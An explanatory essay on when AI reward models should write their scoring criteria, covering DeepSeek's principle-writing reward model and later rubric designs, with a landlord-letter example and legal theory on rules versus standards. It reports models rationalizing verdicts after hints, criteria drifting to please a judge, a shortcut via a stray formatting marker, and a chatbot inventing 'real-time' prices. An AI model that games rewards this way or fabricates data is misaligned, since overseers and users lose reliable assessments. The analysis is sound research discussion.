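# Should AI reward models invent their evaluation criteria case by case?

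## Reward models and the moment when criteria are written

A reward model is a program, usually a language model itself, that scores the answers of another language model, called the policy, so that training can favor the better ones. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes a loop in which the policy writes answers to prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm uses the scores to adjust the policy's internal weights. The loop often runs over thousands of batches of prompts or more, so small quirks in the scoring matter. If the reward model slightly overrates long answers, the policy's answers will probably become long-winded.

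The most common kind of reward model, called a scalar reward model, outputs a single number. Its builders collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, ask people which answer they prefer, and train the model to match those choices with its scores. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if answers A and B get the scores r_A and r_B, the probability that a judge prefers A is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). A one-point lead gives A about a 73% chance of being preferred, and a three-point lead about 95%. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding ten to every score changes nothing. The model gives no reasons for its scores, so someone who finds one odd has nothing else to inspect.

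A generative reward model writes a critique before it gives a score. In the version that Liu, Wang and colleagues built at the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, described in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025), the model critiques the answers in ordinary prose, and a simple rule extracts a score from the text, by default a whole number from 1 to 10. Language models pick their words with some randomness, so a second run can yield a different critique and score. Liu and colleagues make use of this variation by summing the scores of many runs, which gives a finer result. *RLBFF* (2025), which covers both generative and non-generative reward models, reports that the generative kind is roughly a hundred times slower.

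A program can score a sum by comparing the result with the known answer, or a piece of code by running tests. A condolence letter has no single correct answer, and many different letters would be good for different reasons. Liu and colleagues note that the criteria in such general domains are more varied and complex, and that there is often no reference answer to compare with. Scoring then requires some account of what "good" means for the particular task.

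A rubric is a written account of this kind. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to educational measurement and defines a rubric as a structured set of explicit criteria for assessing a model's outputs. Lambert reprints one for a museum curator who wants five obscure artifacts for an exhibition. Some of its criteria are hard rules (exactly five artifacts, each from a different culture and period), while others are softer, such as language that stimulates curiosity. A language model, called the judge, scores the answer on each criterion. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) gives a formula for turning these scores into a reward. Each score is multiplied by its criterion's weight and the results are added, which leaves open who writes the criteria and when.

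Fixed written principles came into AI training in 2022 with Anthropic's Constitutional AI method. A model judged the harmlessness of answers by about ten short principles, in place of human labels (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022, *Constitutional AI*). The researchers said they had chosen the principles in a "fairly ad hoc" way for research purposes. According to *EvoRS* (2026), rubric-based training has since moved from broad principles to rubrics for a single task or query, and lately to criteria that a model generates or updates during training, sometimes by comparing answers.

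### Four arrangements

What distinguishes these methods, for present purposes, is how much the writer of the criteria has in view.

| Arrangement | Time of writing | In view at that time |
|---|---|---|
| No stated criteria | Never | – |
| Fixed criteria | Before any query arrives | Neither query nor answers |
| Frozen criteria | After the query, before any answer | The query |
| Response-aware criteria | After one or more answers | The query and the answers |

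Hu, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *CE-RM* that a model asked only for an analysis and a score will often construct criteria implicitly as it reasons. These criteria aren't written in a list that anyone could check or reuse.

Fixed criteria are one list used for many queries, as in Constitutional AI, while frozen criteria are written for a single query. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) gives instructions for producing frozen criteria. A model reads only the user's request, and it must not answer the request or invent details about any candidate answer. It identifies the task and its explicit constraints, outlines what a strong answer would cover and how answers are most likely to fail, and then writes four to seven questions, each checkable on its own. The same questions then apply to every answer to that request.

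A rubric built around a reference answer is a borderline case, because it stays fixed whatever the policy answers but has still been shaped by an answer. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) notes that when a reference answer exists, builders can give it to the model that writes the rubric, and that the rubric has to come from the query alone only when there is no reference answer.

Response-aware criteria also come in more than one form. In one set-up that Hu and colleagues compare, the model is given a single answer, writes criteria for it and scores it, so two answers to the same query may be scored on different criteria. DeepSeek's method, Self-Principled Critique Tuning, trains a model to write its principles based on the query and all the answers. Jia, Yang and colleagues at Alibaba give the fullest defense of response-aware criteria in *Open Rubric System* (2026), arguing that no one writing a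 rubric in advance can anticipate which dimensions will matter in a particular comparison. Their system first extracts the differences in meaning between two answers, then writes weighted criteria around those differences, following a fixed higher-level guideline on how to write criteria. This approach has some appeal, because a criterion about politeness can't separate two equally polite answers.

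The distinction between frozen and response-aware criteria is less clear than the table suggests. Liu and Wang (2026) observe in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* that some models that write criteria from the query alone learned to do so from examples that a stronger model wrote by contrasting preferred and rejected answers. Such a model may carry over the bias of its examples, even though it writes its criteria without seeing the responses to the current query.

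### A letter to a landlord

A hypothetical case shows how it can matter when the criteria are written. A tenant writes, "My landlord has kept my $1,200 deposit. Write him a letter asking for it back." Answer A is short and firm. It states the sum and the date she moved out, demands payment within fourteen days, and says she will otherwise go to small claims court. Answer B is two pages long. It cites the state's deposit statute by section number and several court decisions, states the sum, and asks for the money near the end, but gives no deadline or next step.

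With no stated criteria, the judge might give B an 8 and A a 7 and call B "more thorough". The judge may have preferred B for its citations or just for its length, and a reader can't tell which from the score.

Now suppose the judge has a fixed list of criteria: be helpful, be honest, avoid harm. Both letters are honest and neither is harmful, so the choice depends on which is more helpful. The judge still has to decide what "helpful" means for a deposit letter, which was the original question.

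Under frozen criteria, the criteria writer sees only the tenant's request. A plausible list would include stating the sum, asking plainly for the money, setting a deadline, and naming a next step. Letter A meets all four criteria and Letter B meets two. The criteria writer may well think of the law unprompted and add "cites the statute" as a fifth, but A still wins, four to three.

The response-aware writer compares the letters, and the most obvious difference is the citations. In the scoring method of Jia and colleagues, the judge compares the two answers on each criterion from −2 to +2 (here, positive numbers favor A), and the system takes a weighted average. Suppose "makes a clear demand with a deadline" has weight 3 and scores +1, while "keeps a firm, civil tone" has weight 2 and scores 0. The average is 3/5, or +0.6, and A wins. If the writer adds "cites the statute" with weight 3 and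 it scores −2, the average becomes (3 + 0 − 6)/8, or about −0.38, and B wins. This one criterion reverses the verdict, and it may be on the list only because B happened to be full of statutes. If B had been about the tenant's sick child, the extra criterion might have been "conveys the hardship".

A criterion drawn from letter B is not necessarily a mistake. Landlords may pay faster when they see a section number, and someone writing criteria without seeing B may not have thought of that. If so, the criterion reflects something true about deposit letters. It's also possible that the criterion favors B only because it was taken from B. The list of criteria looks the same either way, so the only way to tell is to find out what the tenant needed, independently of both letters.

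Looking for differences between answers also hides what they have in common. Suppose neither letter tells the landlord where to send the money. Someone writing criteria to separate A from B has no reason to mention this, since both letters omit it. Liu and Wang make the general objection that criteria drawn from observed answers may overlook requirements that all of those answers satisfy or all violate.

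### What is at stake

The example already involves four properties that one might want from a reward model, and each calls for its own kind of evidence.

Fidelity is how well a score reflects what a good answer to this particular query requires. A reward model can often pick the answer that people prefer and still have low fidelity, so accuracy at predicting preferences is not enough to measure it. *RubricBench* (2026) makes it possible to compare a model's criteria with criteria that people wrote for the same instruction. Liu and Wang made this comparison for a criteria-writing model before and after extra training that rewarded it whenever its criteria led the judge to the preferred answer. Average accuracy over eleven benchmark tests rose from 68.1% to 69.1%, but agreement with the expert criteria on instruction-following prompts fell from 46.3 to 38.1 on a 100-point measure that penalizes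 both missing and superfluous criteria. The model dropped some plain requirements that the experts had included, such as writing entirely in Spanish, and added generic qualities such as accuracy. Experts can be wrong too, so agreement with their criteria is still a proxy for fidelity. It would count in favor of query-specific criteria if they recovered requirements that a fixed list misses, and against them if they mostly repeated whatever the available answers happened to contain.

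Consistency has two senses here. Within one query, it means that the same letter gets the same score on a second run, and that A and B face the same demands. Hu and colleagues worry that if a model writes new criteria for each answer, the comparison between answers is biased from the start. Across similar queries, it means that if another tenant sends a near-identical request next week, her letter should have to meet much the same demands. Frozen criteria ensure that A and B are judged by the same list, but next week's list may or may not include the statute. To test consistency within a query, one scores the same answer many times and measures the spread. To test it across queries, one compares the criteria and scores that near-identical queries receive. A narrow spread doesn't prove quality, since a judge that gave every letter a 7 would have no spread at all.

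Predictability is how well someone can tell in advance what will earn reward. It was one of the motives behind Constitutional AI. Bai and colleagues complained that nobody can grasp the collective impact of tens of thousands of human labels, and hoped to do better with a simple list of principles. Anyone can read a fixed list before training begins. A frozen list is written only once there is a query, and a response-aware list only once there are answers, so beforehand an outsider can read only the general guideline for writing them. We could test whether reading the fixed list helps by giving people the list and two letters and asking them to forecast the verdict. If they do no better than people without the list, then it didn't make the reward more predictable, even though it was short and public.

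The last property is resistance to post-hoc rationalization, which means giving reasons that justify a verdict but did not produce it. The judge might prefer letter B for its length and only afterwards come up with the criterion "cites the statute". Its written reasoning could look exactly the same as if the citations had decided the matter, so reading it more closely won't help. Removing the citations from B while keeping its length might reveal the difference. If the judge now prefers A, the citations probably determined the original verdict. If it still prefers B and offers a new criterion about "thorough context", the old criterion seems to have been a rationalization.

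Frozen criteria can't be tailored to B, because they are written before B exists. A judge can still rationalize, though, by reading "asks plainly for the money" generously when scoring B. Liu and Wang tried to keep known outcomes out of their training examples by not showing the model that wrote them which answer people had preferred. They used the preferences only afterwards, to discard examples whose scores disagreed, and kept about 73% of the preference pairs. This is an improvement because the reasoning was not written to fit a known verdict, but the filter still selects for reasoning that happened to reach it.

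A reward model that writes new criteria for each query can require the deposit letter to include a deadline, which no general constitution would mention. But it may also apply different criteria to two tenants with the same problem, and nobody can read those criteria before the query arrives. If the model sees the answers first, the criteria may also follow from the verdict they are supposed to support. Lawyers face a related choice between rules, which get their content before anyone acts, and standards, which get it when a court decides. For reward models, the question is how much case-by-case criteria improve fidelity, how much they weaken the other three properties, and how far the balance changes when the criteria come before the answers.

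## How a reward model is trained to write its own principles

Self-Principled Critique Tuning, which DeepSeek published in April 2025, trains a reward model to write principles for each query and then score answers by them. Liu and colleagues built their main version, DeepSeek-GRM-27B, from Google's open model Gemma-2-27B. They tested most parts of the method separately, so readers can estimate what the principles contribute.

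### From a query to scores

Call the query x and the candidate answers y1 to yn. The model works in three steps:

- principles (p1, …, pm) ~ P(x, y1, …, yn)
- critique C ~ R(x, y1, …, yn, p1, …, pm)
- scores (S1, …, Sn) = extract(C), each a whole number from 1 to 10

The sign ~ means "sampled from", so another run may give different principles. P and R are the same language model, which writes the principles and the critique as one text. P takes both the query and the answers as input, so the principles depend on both. The principles are part of the model's output, so training can change them, unlike the fixed list in Constitutional AI.

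The model's prompt already contains four fixed criteria (instruction adherence, usefulness, level of detail and relevance) and describes what earns 9 or 10 points on each, what earns 6 to 8, and so on. The model is then instructed to add further criteria specific to the query, with weights, and to give each answer one overall score, which need not equal the weighted sum.

In one published example, the model had to compare two solutions to a programming exercise. It gave 40% of the weight to calculating a number sequence correctly and the rest to base cases, loop logic and output format. It wrote its critique under those headings but itemized the scores under the four fixed headings, giving 8 for instruction adherence, 7 for usefulness, 8 for detail, 9 for relevance and 8 overall. The query-specific criteria may have influenced the overall score, but the model didn't visibly use their stated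 weights to calculate it.

### A preliminary test that used the answer key

Before training anything, Liu and colleagues checked whether principles help a model pick the better of two answers. They tested this on Chat Hard, a set of difficult chat comparisons, and IFEval, a set about following instructions. Random guessing would score about 50% on either.

| Judge and principles | Chat Hard | IFEval |
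|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, none | 76.1 | 56.0 |
| GPT-4o, self-written | 75.9 | 55.6 |
| GPT-4o, filtered | 77.8 | 57.5 |
| Gemma-2-27B, none | 59.1 | 56.1 |
| Gemma-2-27B, self-written | 64.0 | 55.8 |
| Gemma-2-27B, filtered | 68.0 | 57.3 |

Self-written principles did not help GPT-4o, and they helped the weaker Gemma on one of two sets. Filtered principles helped in every case, and the researchers concluded that proper principles improve rewards. But to get the filtered principles, they had GPT-4o write principles and scores four times for each comparison, then kept the principles whose scores agreed with the labeled winner. A reward model can't use this filter when it scores new answers, because they have no labeled winner.

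The filter may also have revealed which answer was labeled the winner. If GPT-4o saw the answers when it wrote its principles, as in the full method, the principles could indicate which one won. In the landlord example, if the short letter is the labeled winner, "keeps it brief" survives the filter and "covers the legal background" doesn't, so a judge who reads "keeps it brief" has nearly been told which letter won. Comparing a model's criteria with criteria that people wrote, as RubricBench does, avoids this problem. Gemma's gain from 64.0 to 68.0 may also have come from using filtered principles written by GPT-4o, a stronger writer. Even with principles filtered by the labels, GPT-4o improved by only 1.7 points on Chat Hard.

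A follow-up with the trained model gave more impressive results. When GPT-4o received unfiltered principles written by DeepSeek-GRM-27B, it reached 78.1 on Chat Hard and 58.3 on IFEval, close to DeepSeek-GRM-27B's own accuracy of 78.3 and 59.8. GPT-4o would be expected to come this close if the principles were good, but also if they revealed which answer DeepSeek-GRM-27B rated higher.

### Fine-tuning on judgments that came out right

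Training has two stages. In the first, called rejective fine-tuning, an older DeepSeek model wrote three judgments for each comparison, each with principles, a critique and scores. The researchers threw out every judgment that didn't score the answer labeled best strictly above the others. They also threw out comparisons where all three judgments were right, because they were too easy. The new model then learned to imitate the remaining 186,000 or so judgments, alongside about 1.07 million general instruction examples.

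For some comparisons, the older model rarely picked the labeled winner. The researchers therefore added hinted sampling, in which the prompt says which answer is best. The model writes one judgment with this hint, and the researchers keep it if its scores agree with the label. Liu and colleagues note that the model sometimes took shortcuts in these critiques, especially on reasoning tasks. A model told that the second solution is right, for example, can write that the solution's logic is sound without working through it.

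Hinted sampling comes close to deliberately producing post-hoc rationalization, because the model is given the verdict before it writes the principles and the critique. The new model then learns to write similar text without a hint. Some of the hinted reasoning may be good, but the filter uses only the scores, so it doesn't separate good reasoning from rationalization.

On accuracy alone, the hinted judgments were worth keeping. After this first stage, the model averaged 68.8% across four benchmarks with both kinds of judgment, 68.0% without the hinted ones, and 67.4% without the unhinted ones. The researchers suspect that shortcuts made the hinted judgments less valuable.

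### Reinforcement learning on the verdict alone

In the second stage the model writes four full judgments for each comparison and receives a reward for each:

- +1 if the labeled best answer gets the strictly highest score
- −1 otherwise

When there is only one answer, with a right-or-wrong label, the model earns +1 for matching the label. The training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization, turns each reward into an "advantage" by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing the result by the group's standard deviation. It then makes judgments with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

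Suppose the label is A and three of the four judgments match it. The rewards are +1, +1, +1 and −1, with an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.87. Each correct judgment gets an advantage of about +0.58, and the wrong one gets about −1.73. The algorithm applies each judgment's advantage to every word in that judgment, including the principles.

The reward does not depend on whether the principles produced the verdict. One of the correct judgments might list "sets a deadline" and score A higher because A sets one. Another might list "conveys the tenant's hardship", find the letters equal on that point, and still score A higher without giving a reason. Both would get +0.58. The wrong judgment may have had the best list and then misread letter B, but training would still make that list less likely.

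Useful principles make correct verdicts more frequent, so it seems that training should favor them on average. This only applies to principles that the critique uses, however, and training doesn't penalize an irrelevant principle as long as the verdict is correct.

The reward is also wrong whenever the label is wrong. In one comparison that the researchers count as a failure, a user complains that a chatbot's cryptocurrency prices are wrong. In the first answer, the chatbot admits it has no live data and explains how to look up the prices. In the second, it lists five new "real-time" prices, which it presumably made up. DeepSeek-GRM-27B gave the first answer 7 and the second 5, but the second is labeled as better, so in training the model would have received a reward of −1. Many readers would agree with the model's ranking, even though its critique called the second answer's prices accurate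 with no means of checking them.

### What the principles added

After both training stages, DeepSeek-GRM-27B averaged 69.9% in April 2025, compared with 67.5% for a version that didn't write principles. The gap was widest on Reward Bench, a general test of reward models, where the scores were 86.0% and 82.0%.

Writing principles helped, but the comparison doesn't show why. The principles may have directed the critique to the right features, or the model may have benefited from writing more before scoring. The ablation has no version that writes something else of the same length.

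In *RM-R1* (May 2025), Chen, Li and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model with a reward for the right verdict and let it reason freely, which brought it to 89.5% on Reward Bench. When they also told it to write a rubric, it reached 90.1%. This 0.6-point difference is much smaller than DeepSeek's four-point difference, which fits the idea that much of the benefit comes from reasoning at length. The comparison is only suggestive because the two teams used different base models and training data.

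Principles are also of limited use to a judge that can't apply them. On questions with checkable answers, DeepSeek-GRM-27B scored 59.8%, below the 66.7% of a scalar reward model that DeepSeek trained from the same base. With the correct answer in its prompt, it scored 91.6%. "The solution must be correct" is a sound principle, but the model often couldn't tell whether a solution met it. In a sample of errors, the researchers likewise found that the principles were mostly sound and that the critiques or weights were faulty.

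### Voting over many sets of principles

When Liu and colleagues add up the scores of many runs, they also combine many sets of principles. Take three runs on the landlord letters:

| Run | Main principle | Letter A | Letter B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Legal authority | 6 | 8 |
| 2 | Clear demand | 9 | 5 |
| 3 | Tone and length | 7 | 6 |
| Total | | 22 | 19 |

The first run alone would have picked B. Each set of principles covers only some aspects of the letters, and the total across runs depends less on which aspects the first set covered.

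Suppose that a run scores A one point higher on average, with a standard deviation of three points, and that errors are independent across runs and roughly bell-shaped. A single run then scores A higher about 63% of the time. Adding up the scores from eight runs puts A ahead about 83% of the time, and adding up 32 runs does so about 97% of the time. More runs help because A's expected lead grows in proportion to the number of runs, while the random spread grows only with the square root of that number.

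Voting can't remove an error that all runs share. If every run gives B two extra points for its length, the average lead over B becomes −1, and a vote across 32 runs will choose B about 97% of the time.

Adding scores also breaks ties. For the programming exercise above, three runs scored the two solutions 8–8, 5–9 and 7–10. The first run was a tie, but the totals of 20 and 27 identify the better solution.

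On the four benchmarks, DeepSeek-GRM-27B scored 67.9% with one random sample, 70.6% with eight and 71.0% with 32. The same model scored 69.9% when it always chose its most likely next word. Using 32 samples therefore adds 3.1 points over a single random sample, but 1.1 points over always choosing the most likely word.

It's also unclear how much of the gain from voting comes from variety in the principles. Voting over eight samples raised the full model's accuracy from 69.9% to 70.6% and that of the version without principles from 67.5% to 68.0%, nearly the same gain. Principles made the model more accurate, but these results show little sign that they made voting much more effective.

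The best result, 72.8%, needed a second model, a "meta" reward model that takes a judgment and outputs a single number for how likely its verdict is to be correct. Only the 16 highest-scoring of the 32 judgments count in the vote. For the programming exercise, the meta model scored the tied run −15.8 and the other two 1.3 and 1.7, which seems sensible. But it was trained on labels of right and wrong verdicts and outputs only a number, so a model of the opaque kind selects which written judgments count.

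In *Beyond Length Scaling*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) pooled the principles from several sampled critiques into one critique, removed duplicates and the rarest principles, and trained a model on the result. Its accuracy on matters of preference was 69.3%, up from 68.2% for a model trained on ordinary critiques, but its accuracy on questions with a correct answer fell from 72.2% to 70.2%. A wider list of principles helps when judging something like a letter, which can be good in several ways, but for a sum it's better to work out the answer.

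DeepSeek's scores date from April 2025, and later models have scored higher. In March 2026, Zhang and colleagues measured 65.2% on five benchmarks for a smaller, 16-billion-parameter DeepSeek-GRM, 79.4% for their own 8-billion-parameter model and 87.2% for Google's general-purpose Gemini 3 Flash.

### Later designs

RM-R1 keeps both of DeepSeek's main choices. Its model reads the two answers before it writes a weighted rubric, and the reward is again +1 or −1 for the verdict. RM-R1 also adds a step that sorts queries by type. For math and code, the model first solves the problem itself, and it writes a rubric only for chat and safety queries.

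Its training examples came from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which got about a quarter of the verdicts wrong. For those cases, Chen and colleagues used hinted sampling with a stronger model. They gave OpenAI's o3 the faulty reasoning and the correct verdict, and o3 wrote new reasoning to match that verdict.

They also found a flaw in a popular collection of preference data. In roughly 30% of it, the rejected answers always contained a stray formatting marker that the accepted ones lacked. They removed this part. Otherwise, a model could have earned +1 on these pairs by detecting the marker, regardless of the rubric it wrote.

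*CDRRM* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) bases its criteria most heavily on the answers being judged. A large model first profiles each answer, quoting passages as evidence, and then writes a short list of criteria that explains why the preferred answer won. The lists are filtered to keep those that lead to the right verdict, and a smaller model trains on 3,000 of them to write criteria while seeing both answers. With these criteria, an 8-billion-parameter judge without special training averaged 85.8% on three benchmarks in March 2026, compared with 76.4% with no rubric and 79.0% with rubrics made without the profiling step.

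In the paper's own example, a user asks for an executive summary of a company's website. One answer is a compact paragraph, and the other has headings and bullet points and breaks off mid-sentence. The model writes two rules: the summary must not be cut off mid-sentence, and it must not include unrequested headings or bullets. The first rule is an improvement, because a judge without a rubric had missed the broken ending. But both rules describe faults in the second answer, so choosing them already decides the comparison. Neither rule covers whether the description of the company is true.

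*EnGRICH* (October 2026) goes further by requiring each point to be a claim about a named answer. Its instructions forbid the writer to assume a preferred response, but the writer may still do so.

Other teams don't show the model the answers when it is in use. In *OpenRubrics*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) give a language model a query and its ranked answers, and ask for criteria that explain the ranking. They keep the criteria that favor the labeled winner when applied to the answers. A second model then learns to write such criteria from the query alone, so they stay the same whatever the answers are, and a developer can store them for reuse.

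The second model can't predict that an answer will break off mid-sentence, so it presumably learns which requirements tend to separate preferred answers from rejected ones, along with any bias in its examples.

In the February 2026 version of the paper, the 8-billion-parameter system averaged 70.1%, compared with 57.7% for the same base model with prompting alone. Taking a majority vote over five samples from the judge raised the average to 73.0%, and this gain apparently does not require the criteria to vary.

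Rubric-ARM alternates between training the criteria writer and training the judge. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, first train both on examples like those in OpenRubrics. They then hold the writer fixed, store one rubric per query, and reward the judge for correct verdicts and for addressing every criterion. Next they hold the judge fixed and give the writer a reward of 1 if the judge reaches the labeled verdict and 0 if not. If both were trained at once, each would have to adapt to changes in the other. They train the judge first because the writer's early exploration would otherwise add too much noise to the training signal.

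This criteria-writing model never sees an answer, but it can adapt to its judge, because a criterion earns reward if that judge reads it and then picks the labeled winner, even if a person would not find the criterion sensible. Liu and Wang used a similar reward, and their model drifted away from the experts' criteria. They note that telling two answers apart is a different target from fidelity to the task. In *C2* (2026), the judge first assesses whether a rubric is helpful or misleading.

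| Design | Date | In view when writing | What trains the writer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Principled Critique Tuning | April 2025 | Query and answers | Judgments with correct verdicts, some hinted; then +1 or −1 for the verdict |
| RM-R1 | May 2025 | Query and answers | Stronger models' judgments, some repaired to fit the label; then +1 or −1 |
| OpenRubrics | October 2025 | Query | Criteria from a model that knew the winner |
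| Rubric-ARM | February 2026 | Query | Similar examples; then 1 or 0 for the judge's verdict |
| CDRRM | March 2026 | Query and answers | Criteria from a model that knew the winner |

The published scores are too inconsistent to rank these designs and so determine whether the writer should see the answers. The 8-billion-parameter OpenRubrics model scores 62.2% on the RM-Bench benchmark in the CDRRM paper, but 74.0% in the comparison by Zhang and colleagues from the same month. Different versions or settings may explain the gap, but it is larger than most of the improvements in dispute.

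### When only the verdict earns reward

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, measured how training a reward model only on its verdicts affects the reasons it gives. Given two answers, their model writes criteria, chooses A, B or a tie on each one, and then chooses an overall winner. They tested it on comparisons for which people had written detailed feedback, using another language model to turn that feedback into reference criteria and judgments.

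Reinforcement learning on the verdict alone raised the model's overall accuracy in picking the better answer from 72.8% to 74.9%. But its accuracy in judging answers on individual criteria fell from 58.6% to 54.3%, and the match between its criteria and the human ones fell from 30.2 to 27.4 on a 100-point scale. One would expect this if the model had learned to adjust its findings to fit a winner chosen on other grounds.

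Their remedy adds a second reward. A separate model is given the query, the two answers and a single criterion, and judges which answer does better on it. The second reward is based on the share of criteria on which the two models agree, so it falls if the reward model picks answer A on every criterion when some are ties. They also use high-quality reference rubrics during training to guide which criteria the reward model writes. With both additions, overall accuracy reached 76.7% and accuracy on individual criteria reached 65.8% in November 2026.

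In this experiment, improving the reasons didn't reduce accuracy. But the added reward checks only whether each finding is correct, not whether it determined the verdict. A model could judge every criterion correctly and still choose the winner by length.

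## Legal theory: rules, standards and deciding case by case

A legislature that wants safer roads can set a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, or it can require drivers to keep to a reasonable speed and leave judges to decide afterwards what was reasonable. Lawyers call the speed limit a rule and the duty to drive reasonably a standard. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes the two by when a law gets its content and treats the level of detail as a separate question, so a hundred-page table of speed limits for different roads and weather is still a rule.

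The conduct that a reward model judges is the policy's answer. Response-aware criteria work like standards, because they get their content after the answer exists. Frozen criteria are rules by Kaplow's definition, although the policy never sees them. A fixed criterion such as "be helpful" looks like a rule but works more like the standard "drive reasonably", because the judge supplies most of its content after the answer is written.

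### Costs of writing and costs of applying

Kaplow argues on economic grounds that rules usually cost more to create, while standards cost more to apply. Suppose that writing a rule costs *F*, that each case costs *a* under the rule and *b* under the standard, and that the standard costs nothing to write. Over *N* cases, the rule costs *F* + *aN* and the standard costs *bN*. The rule is therefore cheaper when *N* exceeds *F*/(*b* − *a*).

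With F = 10,000, a = 1 and b = 5, the two cost the same at 2,500 cases:

| Cases | Cost of the rule | Cost of the standard |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 11,000 | 5,000 |
| 2,500 | 12,500 | 12,500 |
| 10,000 | 20,000 | 50,000 |

Applying the law to a case takes effort from the people who try to work out in advance what it requires, as well as from the court. Driving speed is therefore a good subject for rules, since millions of drivers need to know every day how fast they may go.

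A language model that writes criteria with little effort brings b close to a. If b is 1.1, the rule saves effort overall only after 100,000 cases. Freezing the criteria for each query might produce a figure like this, because if a list takes 0.8 to write and eight answers to the same query share it, writing adds 0.1 per answer. If the model writes a new list for every answer, writing adds the full 0.8, and the fixed list then saves effort overall after 12,500 answers.

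A training run can score millions of answers, and at that volume the fixed list still takes fewer resources with these numbers, even if query-specific criteria are easy to write. A model can also draft the fixed list. If this lowers F from 10,000 to 100, the fixed list breaks even after 1,000 answers, even when b is 1.1.

The result changes once we count the cost of mistakes. Suppose that a wrong verdict costs 20, and that fixed criteria give the wrong verdict in 10% of cases and query-specific criteria in 7%. The fixed list's extra mistakes then cost an average of 0.6 per case. When b − a is 4, the fixed list still saves 3.4 per case and pays for itself after about 2,900 cases. When b − a is 0.1, it loses 0.5 per case, so it never pays for itself. If we keep b − a at 0.1 but swap the error rates, the fixed list saves 0.7 per case. These numbers are invented, but they show why Kaplow's cost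 argument can't settle the question for reward models. When criteria cost almost nothing to write, the choice depends mainly on which ones lead to fewer and less serious mistakes.

Casey and Niblett (2015), in *The Death of Rules and Standards*, predicted that technology would make the choice between rules and standards unnecessary. Lawmakers would state a goal, and machines would translate it into a vast catalog of simple commands, which they call micro-directives. For example, a driver's dashboard might show the speed limit for the road she is on in the current rain. The command would be as clear as a rule and would fit the circumstances as well as a standard.

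Frozen criteria come close to this, but the driver learns her limit before she drives, whereas the policy isn't shown the criteria and receives a score only after it writes its answer. Developers could put the criteria in the policy's prompt during training, but the policy would then be trained with instructions that a tenant who wants a letter won't provide.

Micro-directives also need a precise goal. A program designed only to prevent accidents would set every speed limit at zero, so somebody has to decide how much a quicker journey is worth. In DeepSeek's training, the preference labels take the place of that decision, even where they are wrong.

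Endicott and Yeung (2021) argue that unrestrained personalization of law is incompatible with the rule of law because of the agency that the state should accord to individuals and to itself. The concern for individuals has little force for an AI model in training, which isn't a citizen planning her life. The concern for the state's own agency applies more clearly to developers, who may stop deciding what they want to reward if they leave every criterion to a reward model.

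### Reasons to settle the criteria in advance

*The Rule of Law as a Law of Rules* (Scalia, 1989) takes from Aristotle the view that personal rule should cover only matters for which general rules are impractical. Antonin Scalia, then a U.S. Supreme Court justice, argued that general rules help courts treat like cases alike and let people know what to expect. He also argued that they restrain the judge who announces them, because a judge who commits to a general ground can't easily abandon it in a later case, when the facts may make him want the opposite result.

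The argument about restraint applies well to the landlord letters, because a judge with frozen criteria can't add "cites the statute" after noticing the citations in letter B. But the criteria restrain the judge for only one query, since the next tenant's letter gets a new list. Using the same list for every query restrains the judge across queries, as Scalia wanted, provided that its terms are specific enough to decide which response is better.

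Scalia accepted that courts would never get rid of balancing tests and expected to write some himself. *The Rule of Law's Lack of Rules* (Bernstein, 2025) restates the complaint that judge-made standards give inconsistent results in lower courts. Rules can also give inconsistent results. *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries* (Nay, 2023) cites an experiment in which 52 programmers separately wrote code to enforce simple speed limits. Their programs issued very different numbers of tickets for the same driving data. Even a numerical rule leaves something to decide, such as whether ten minutes of speeding is one violation or several.

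The legal philosopher Lon Fuller described the dangers of judging without rules in *The Morality of Law* (1964), through a story about a king called Rex. Rex repeals all the laws and finds he can't write new ones. He decides to judge every dispute himself, hoping that general rules will emerge, but after hundreds of decisions neither he nor his subjects can find a pattern. Rex then writes a code and keeps it secret, and his subjects object. Next he offers to decide each year's disputes at the start of the following year, giving full reasons that won't bind his later decisions. His subjects object again, because they need to know the rules before they act.

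Reward models can repeat several of Rex's failures. Frozen criteria are hidden from the policy, like Rex's secret code, and response-aware criteria come with reasons that need not apply to the next case. But Rex fails at first because he is bad at generalizing. Judging case by case can produce a pattern, as it did when English judges built up much of the law of contract and negligence from individual cases. We can test whether a given reward model produces one, for example by asking people to predict its next verdict after reading several hundred earlier ones.

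Frederick Schauer explained in "Giving Reasons" (1995) how reasons can create such a pattern. A reason is more general than the decision it supports. A judge who prefers letter A "because it sets a deadline" has taken a position on other deposit letters too, and would need to explain why if she ignored deadlines next week. A reward model can write the same sentence without being bound by it, because the model has no record of the criterion when the next query arrives unless somebody stores it. Developers can still check the model's consistency by applying the criterion to other letters and seeing whether its verdicts agree.

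In *Playing by the Rules* (1991), Schauer also defended rules that sometimes give the wrong result. Suppose a restaurant bans dogs so that diners aren't disturbed. The ban keeps out a quiet guide dog and lets in a noisy parrot. If the owner enforces the ban only when it serves its purpose, he isn't really following a rule. Turning away the guide dog looks foolish, but a waiter who can make exceptions will make some bad ones. Following the rule makes sense when we trust it more than the waiter's judgment. By this reasoning, the case for fixed criteria is weakest when a reward model knows more about deposit letters than the people who wrote its list.

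### Where general rules fail

In "Problems with Rules" (1995), Cass Sunstein objects that rules cover cases they shouldn't and miss cases they should cover, which lawyers call over- and under-inclusion. A criterion that rewards citations might improve medical answers, but it would also reward citations in a condolence letter, where they are out of place. Rules also become outdated as circumstances change.

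Kaplow's distinction between timing and detail partly answers this objection. Developers can add exceptions to a fixed list ("cite sources, except in personal letters") without waiting to see the answers. But they can only write exceptions for situations they foresee, and a general-purpose model receives requests that nobody foresaw. Query-specific criteria have their clearest advantage on those requests.

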